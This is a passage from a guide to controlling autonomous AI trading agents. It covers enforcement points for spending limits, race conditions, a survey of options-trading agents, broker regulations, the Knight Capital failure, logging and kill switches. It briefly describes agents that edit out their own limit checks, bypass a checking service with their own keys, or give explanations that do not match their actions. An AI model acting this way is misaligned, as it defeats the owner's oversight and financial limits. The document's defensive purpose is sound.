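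A good result from an ordered test covers only one later period. It is more useful if the owner can see the agent's results separately for calm, rising and falling markets, because an average hides whether a policy works in only one of them.

An agent's record no longer fully applies once the agent changes. If the provider replaces the model after 300 clean episodes, the bound on the breach rate applies only to the old version, and the new one has no completed episodes. Accumulating memory also changes an agent, though less obviously. With six months of notes, it may interpret the same price differently than it did when the record began. Losing memory can matter just as much, as it did in the Lobstar Wilde transfer.

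To check a new version before it trades, an owner can save the inputs from past days, run both versions on them and compare their orders. A language model may produce different orders from the same input, so the owner should first run the old version twice to see how much variation is normal.

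## Where limits are enforced and who watches the agent

Suppose the owner in the running case lets the agent buy at most $1,000 of shares a day, and the agent wants to buy $400 worth. On its way to the market, the order passes through up to five places where a program could check it against the limit. These places differ in who can change the limit and in what happens to orders when the check stops working.

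### Five places for one order

| Place | Who can change the limit | If the check breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The owner | The order goes out |
| Agent's own code | The developer, and the agent if it can edit files or settings | The agent crashes, or the order goes out |
| Separate checking service | Whoever has its login | The owner chooses in advance whether to refuse or allow orders |
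| Broker or wallet | The company, and the customer within the options it offers | Usually no orders go through, including sales |
| Exchange | The exchange | Trading may stop for everyone |

A limit written in the prompt gives the weakest protection, because the model has to remember the day's earlier purchases, add them up correctly and then comply. Wang and colleagues write that models in the *Prediction Arena* trial frequently ignored risk guidance in their prompts, but Zhang and colleagues, who ran the trial, report no such finding. Lamb and colleagues' tests are better evidence, because their untrained models often overspent a budget shown to them at every turn.

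The agent's own code can refuse an order regardless of what the model wrote. Raven-Agent's code, for example, enforces caps and rejects orders that are based on old market data or are for contracts not on an approved list. But an agent that can edit its own files may treat the refusal as a bug and fix it. A developer can also disable the check by accident, for instance by setting the program to continue after any error, so that a database fault removes the limit. And a check does nothing unless the program calls it. Wang and Saxena found that Webull's software for agents includes caps on the value and quantity of an order, but the code for option orders never uses them.

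A separate checking service runs under a different login from the agent's. The agent sends it each proposed order, and the service forwards the orders that pass to the broker. This works only if the service alone holds the key to the brokerage account, since an agent with its own key can bypass the checks. The owner also has to decide what happens when the service is down. Refusing every order keeps the limit intact but stops the agent from selling, so stop-loss orders should already be in place at the broker. Allowing every order is usually a bad choice, because a check is most likely to time out when the agent is sending far too many orders.

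An agent can complete some seemingly separate checks by itself. The US broker tastytrade requires a trial run before an order, which produces a token that expires after 60 seconds. The agent can request and use this token without anyone else being involved. The trial run may catch a badly formed order, but it won't detect whether the order is unwise.

For most owners, the broker is the strongest place for a limit, because every order has to pass through it and the agent cannot edit the broker's software. Alpaca, a broker popular with developers, accepts option orders from agents with no confirmation step, but it doesn't let any customer sell uncovered options, so even a badly written agent can't sell them there. TradeStation, by contrast, states that its connector never narrows the account's permissions. A customer who was approved for uncovered options years ago therefore passes that permission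 on to the agent, perhaps without thinking about it. For payments, the company that holds the card or wallet can enforce limits, for example by checking a signed mandate before releasing money.

Exchanges set their own limits to keep the market orderly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reprints in its handbook, requires trading venues to cap the number of orders each member sends per second, manage volatility, and run pre-trade controls. The members are mostly brokers and trading firms, so an exchange doesn't know that a member's customer has a 1,000 dollar limit.

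An owner can enforce limits in several of these places at once. If the service's limit is 1,000 dollars a day and the broker's is 1,200, the broker should never refuse an order for exceeding its daily limit. If it does, the owner knows that the service's check has failed.

### Five orders at once

A check in the right place can still approve too much spending when several orders arrive at once. Suppose the agent has its full 1,000-dollar budget left and sends five 400-dollar orders at the same moment. The checking service handles them in parallel. Each check reads a remaining budget of 1,000 dollars and approves its order before the service subtracts any of the purchases. All five orders go through, and the agent has spent 2,000 dollars.

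Programmers call this a race condition. If the orders had arrived one at a time, the service would have approved two and refused the other three, so a developer who tests it that way will never see the fault. Real agents do send orders together, because a language model can request several tools in a single step. Some of the models that Lamb and colleagues trained made almost two calls per step when steps were scarce. Several agents that share one budget can produce the same error even if each sends only one order. The possible overspend grows with the number of simultaneous orders, so setting the limit slightly lower does not solve the problem.

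The repair is to reserve the money in the same step as the check. The service keeps two totals, money spent and money reserved for orders that are still open, and applies one rule:

if spent + reserved + new order ≤ 1,000, add the new order to reserved and approve it; otherwise refuse it.

No other check may read or change the totals until this step is complete.

| Order | Spent plus reserved before | Result | Spent plus reserved after |
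|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 dollars | Approved | 400 dollars |
| Second | 400 dollars | Approved | 800 dollars |
| Third | 800 dollars | Refused | 800 dollars |
| Fourth | 800 dollars | Refused | 800 dollars |
| Fifth | 800 dollars | Refused | 800 dollars |

Ordinary databases can do this, either by locking the record during the check or with a single command such as "subtract 400 if at least 400 is left". An owner who runs two copies of the service for reliability has to connect both to the same record, or each copy can approve 800 dollars.

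The service then updates the reservation based on the order's outcome. If the first order costs 390 dollars, the service moves 390 from reserved to spent and releases the other 10. If the broker rejects the order, the service releases all 400. If no reply arrives, the service should keep the money reserved until the broker confirms the result, because the order may have gone through. The service can resend the order under the same order number so that the broker can recognise the duplicate, if its system supports this. Raven-Agent avoids long reservations by using fill-or-kill orders, which the market either completes immediately or cancels.

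Market orders need a larger reservation, since they can cost more than the price at the time of the check. The service could reserve 420 dollars for a 400 dollar order, or accept only limit orders.

A position cap needs the same treatment, except that the service should count a purchase when the agent places it but a sale only when it goes through. Suppose the agent holds 4,800 dollars of a stock under the 5,000 dollar cap, and asks to sell 400 dollars' worth and buy 500. If the service counts the sale immediately, it calculates a holding of 4,900 dollars and approves both orders. If only the purchase then goes through, the agent holds 5,300 dollars, which exceeds the cap.

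### A survey of 26 options-trading systems

Wang and Saxena's October 2026 survey gives the best available count of how often systems have such checks, although it covers only agents that trade options. The researchers found 765 projects through six GitHub searches, then used a keyword filter and read the remaining projects to identify 215 that met their criteria. Developers created 198 of these in 2026, and 129 in the two weeks around a single programming contest.

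They scored 26 systems in detail: all eight broker interfaces they found, both academic systems, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) and nine less popular projects picked to cover a range of designs. They scored each system on 18 safeguards. A system got full credit for a safeguard only if its code, settings or platform rules enforced it outside the model. It got partial credit if the safeguard was optional or relied on the model's cooperation, or if the agent could clear it by itself.

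| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can trade without approval of each order | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | Can reach unbounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Open source, 20 stars or more | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Open source, chosen for variety | 9 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 17 | 10 | 13 |

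The total of 10 out of 22 probably overstates how common these safeguards are, because six of the ten are projects that the researchers picked for their designs. Among the other 15 systems that can place orders, only four enforce a limit outside the model.

The definition is also broad, because it includes mandatory human approval. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation seem to qualify on that basis, though Interactive Brokers may no longer require approval for every client, given the December report that some can authorise agents to trade without confirming each order. Approval also does not limit the size of a loss. An order to sell an uncovered put looks like a routine order that brings in money, so the customer needs to see the largest possible loss on the approval screen.

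A cap on order size leaves a similar gap, because a single uncovered call is a small order with no maximum loss. Four of the 13 systems that can reach unbounded loss have such a cap. Only 4 of the 22 order-placing systems calculate the largest possible loss and enforce a limit on it before the trade. Five have full monitoring with a kill switch, a control that stops the agent's trading at once. None of the 26 compares its market data with an independent source, so the stuck price feed described earlier could mislead any of them.

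The two systems with the most safeguards, eight each, had zero and three stars. No broker interface had more than three safeguards. One of the two eight-safeguard systems, alpaca-options-agent, reverses the usual order. Its code first selects the trades that satisfy its risk rules, and the language model can only reject them. If the model makes a mistake, the agent misses a good trade or accepts a poor one, but any trade it accepts still satisfies the rules.

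The figure of 13 out of 26 describes what an agent could do under the most permissive settings in each system's documentation, on an account with the highest level of options approval. Many customers have neither those settings nor that approval. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous options agent. The scores are somewhat uncertain because one person scored the first group of systems, a language model helped to score the 13 added later, and no second person scored them independently. Scoring also relied on documentation, so a safeguard counts as missing if it is undocumented and as present if it is documented but switched off.

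### Legal duties of brokers and trading firms

The law already requires many professional firms to run checks of this kind. In the United States, the main source is the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must reject:

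- orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- orders whose price or size is outside suitable limits, either singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

Surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial checks, so it can't leave them to a customer's software. It must also review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. The rule does not mention a kill switch.

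The EU's rules for automated trading, known as RTS 6, require a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue it is connected to (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017). The UK has kept a version of these rules. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, adds that a single decision by the firm should be enough to withdraw all of the orders or any subset. This "kill functionality" cancels waiting orders but doesn't close positions the firm already holds.

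RTS 6 also requires pre-trade checks. FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, part of a standard for electronic trading messages, describes two. Price collars block or cancel orders outside set price limits, and maximum order values keep unusually large orders out of the market. The European Commission separates these checks from monitoring during and after trading. During trading, a firm should have real-time alerts for signs of disorderly trading or a breach of its pre-trade limits. Afterwards, it should reconcile its records to control its market and credit risk.

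### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost over $460 million through an error in an automated order system. The SEC gives its account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

The system was a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold the full amount of an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

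In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server and activated Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders after it had completed the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted long positions and $3.15 billion in unwanted short positions.

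Several missing controls would each have limited the damage.

| What Knight had | What it lacked |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| A 2 million dollar limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions | A link from that limit to a program that could refuse orders |
| Position limits for some trading groups | Any allowance in those limits for orders still waiting |
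| A screen that showed positions after each trade | Automatic alerts, and the limits themselves on the screen |
| 97 automatic e-mails about the error before the market opened | A procedure for reading them as warnings |
| Staff who tried to repair the router while it was trading | Instructions on when to disconnect it |

Because of the missing link, Knight's final positions added up to more than 3,000 times the 2 million dollar limit. At an even pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, and anyone watching it had to know the limits by heart.

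Knight's staff tried to repair the router by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse, because the old code remained on those servers and new customer orders then started Power Peg there too.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly 7.5 million dollars after a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems had similar weaknesses. The SEC (2013) announced a settlement of 12 million dollars, less than 3 per cent of the 2012 trading loss, in its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

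Knight did not use a learned agent, but its program had a fault similar to that of the agent in the first section, which buys another 100 dollars of the same share every ten minutes. Both programs failed to track their completed orders. A check that compares orders with instructions would catch either fault, regardless of how the program makes its decisions.

### Whether these duties cover a customer's own agent

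The market access rule applies to the broker, whether a person or a program produces the order. When the agent in the running case buys shares through a US broker with market access, its orders must pass the broker's checks. The customer isn't a broker and has no duties under the rule.

Those checks protect the broker's finances more than the customer's, because the rule requires them to limit the broker's financial exposure. If the agent pays in full for every share, the broker has almost no money at risk, even if the agent loses all 10,000 dollars. The rule doesn't require the broker to enforce the owner's 300 dollar halt. The check for duplicates might stop an agent that sends the same order twenty times in a minute, but it probably wouldn't stop one that repeats a purchase every ten minutes, because many people invest in regular instalments.

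The rule also covers only access to trading securities, such as shares and share options, on exchanges and similar systems. It doesn't cover payments for data or shopping, or trading in any crypto asset that the law doesn't treat as a security. For these, an owner has to rely on whatever limits the wallet or card company offers.

RTS 6 requires investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading to have a kill function (European Commission, 2016). A private person who runs an agent on their own account would not normally be an investment firm, so this duty would not apply to them. The firm that handles their orders may have the duty for its own systems, but its kill switch is for the firm's emergencies, so a customer who wants to stop an agent needs a separate control.

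FINRA also requires US brokers to approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading after considering the customer's experience and finances. That approval is a poor test of an agent, since an experienced customer can connect badly written software. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers approve the agent separately, at its own level, which no request from the agent can raise. They calculate that a level without uncovered options would make unbounded loss impossible on six of the eight broker interfaces, without changing any agent's code.

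As described earlier, FINRA also raised concerns about agents in its 2026 oversight report. FINRA uses such reports to tell brokers what it considers important, and they create no new legal requirements. The report gives brokers a reason to examine their agent services, but it doesn't entitle customers to compensation when an agent misreads an instruction.

The broker's terms usually matter more to the customer. Robinhood's terms, for example, make the customer responsible for losses. Knight paid for its error because the faulty program was its own. Under terms like Robinhood's, a customer whose agent made the same error on a smaller scale would normally pay for it, even if the fault was in a model that another company had built and changed without notice.

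With margin, futures or uncovered options, losses can exceed the deposit. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that an agent's account have a cap that includes borrowed money and that the agent never draw on the owner's main account. If a limit set at the broker fails, the customer may have a better claim, but will need to show what the limit was and when the order went through.

### What to log and when to send an alert

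The most useful log records each order at the moment of the check. For every request it should contain:

- the time, the order and the version of the model and prompt
- the price the agent used and the age of that price
- the amounts spent and reserved before the check
- the decision, with a reason for any refusal
- the broker's order number and the final price

The agent's written explanation is also worth keeping, but the owner shouldn't treat it as an accurate account of why the agent acted. The log has to be stored where the agent can't edit or lose it. A log inside the agent's session could disappear in a crash, as Lobstar Wilde's record of its holdings did.

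A program should compare the log with the broker's own list of trades and holdings at least once a day. If a trade appears only on the broker's list, an order bypassed the checking service. If it appears only in the log, the service may still be reserving money for an order that no longer exists.

Alerts should arrive before a breach. A simple one uses the rate of spending:

time left = remaining budget / spending per hour.

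If the agent has 30 dollars left in its trading cost budget and spent 40 dollars in the last hour, it will run out in 45 minutes at that rate. The owner might want an alert whenever the budget is on pace to run out before the market closes. Alerts are also useful for a sudden jump in turnover and for several refusals in a row, which often mean that the agent doesn't understand the limit.

Warning levels for losses involve a tradeoff. Suppose the agent holds 5,000 dollars of shares with a daily volatility of 2 per cent, returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and prices move only during trading hours. The table shows how often ordinary price changes would reach each level at some point in the day.

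| Loss during the day | Days a year |
|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 80 |
| 200 dollars | 11 |
| 300 dollars (the halt) | Less than 1 |

An owner who receives 80 alerts a year will probably start to ignore them, as Knight's staff ignored their e-mails. Eleven alerts a year seems manageable, and a 200 dollar alert still comes before the halt unless the price jumps past both thresholds at once.

An alert helps only if somebody can respond in time. If a faulty agent buys 100 dollars of shares every ten seconds, an alert at 800 dollars arrives 20 seconds before the 1,000 dollar limit. For fast failures, the program has to act before it notifies the owner. The monitor can also fail. If the checking service receives no signal from it for, say, five minutes, the service can refuse new purchases until the monitor is running again.

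### Stopping and restarting the agent

The checking service and everyone who watches the agent should be able to stop it, but only the owner should be able to restart it. An unnecessary stop usually costs little if the agent holds only shares it has paid for, whereas an unnecessary restart can repeat the original loss. The agent may ask the owner for a restart.

Closing the chat window or shutting down the computer is not enough, because orders already at the broker stay active. A full stop has four steps:

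1. Block new orders at the checking service and withdraw the agent's access at the broker.
2. Cancel waiting purchases, and keep stop-loss orders unless the owner is about to sell the holdings.
3. Get the list of open orders from the broker and confirm that the cancellations worked.
4. Freeze, sell or reduce the remaining positions, according to the rule the owner chose in advance.

Blocking new orders comes first because the agent could otherwise place more while the owner is cancelling the old ones. One button should start the whole sequence, and the owner should test it with a very small order before relying on it.

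Before a restart, the owner needs to know what went wrong and what the account contains. The service should rebuild its totals from the broker's records and carry over the day's spending. If a restart resets the budget to 1,000 dollars, an agent that crashes three times in a day can spend 4,000. The agent also needs its current holdings as an input, since its notes may be wrong or incomplete.

Going back to the previous version of the software can be unsafe, as Knight discovered. The old version may not work with later changes, and the cause may lie somewhere else. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, in the FCA's copy, requires firms to set out how they will test an algorithm before they first use it or make a substantial update. An owner can apply the same rule to a new model or an edited prompt. If the cause is still unclear, the owner can run the agent for a day with its orders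 going to the log instead of the broker, then check what it would have bought.
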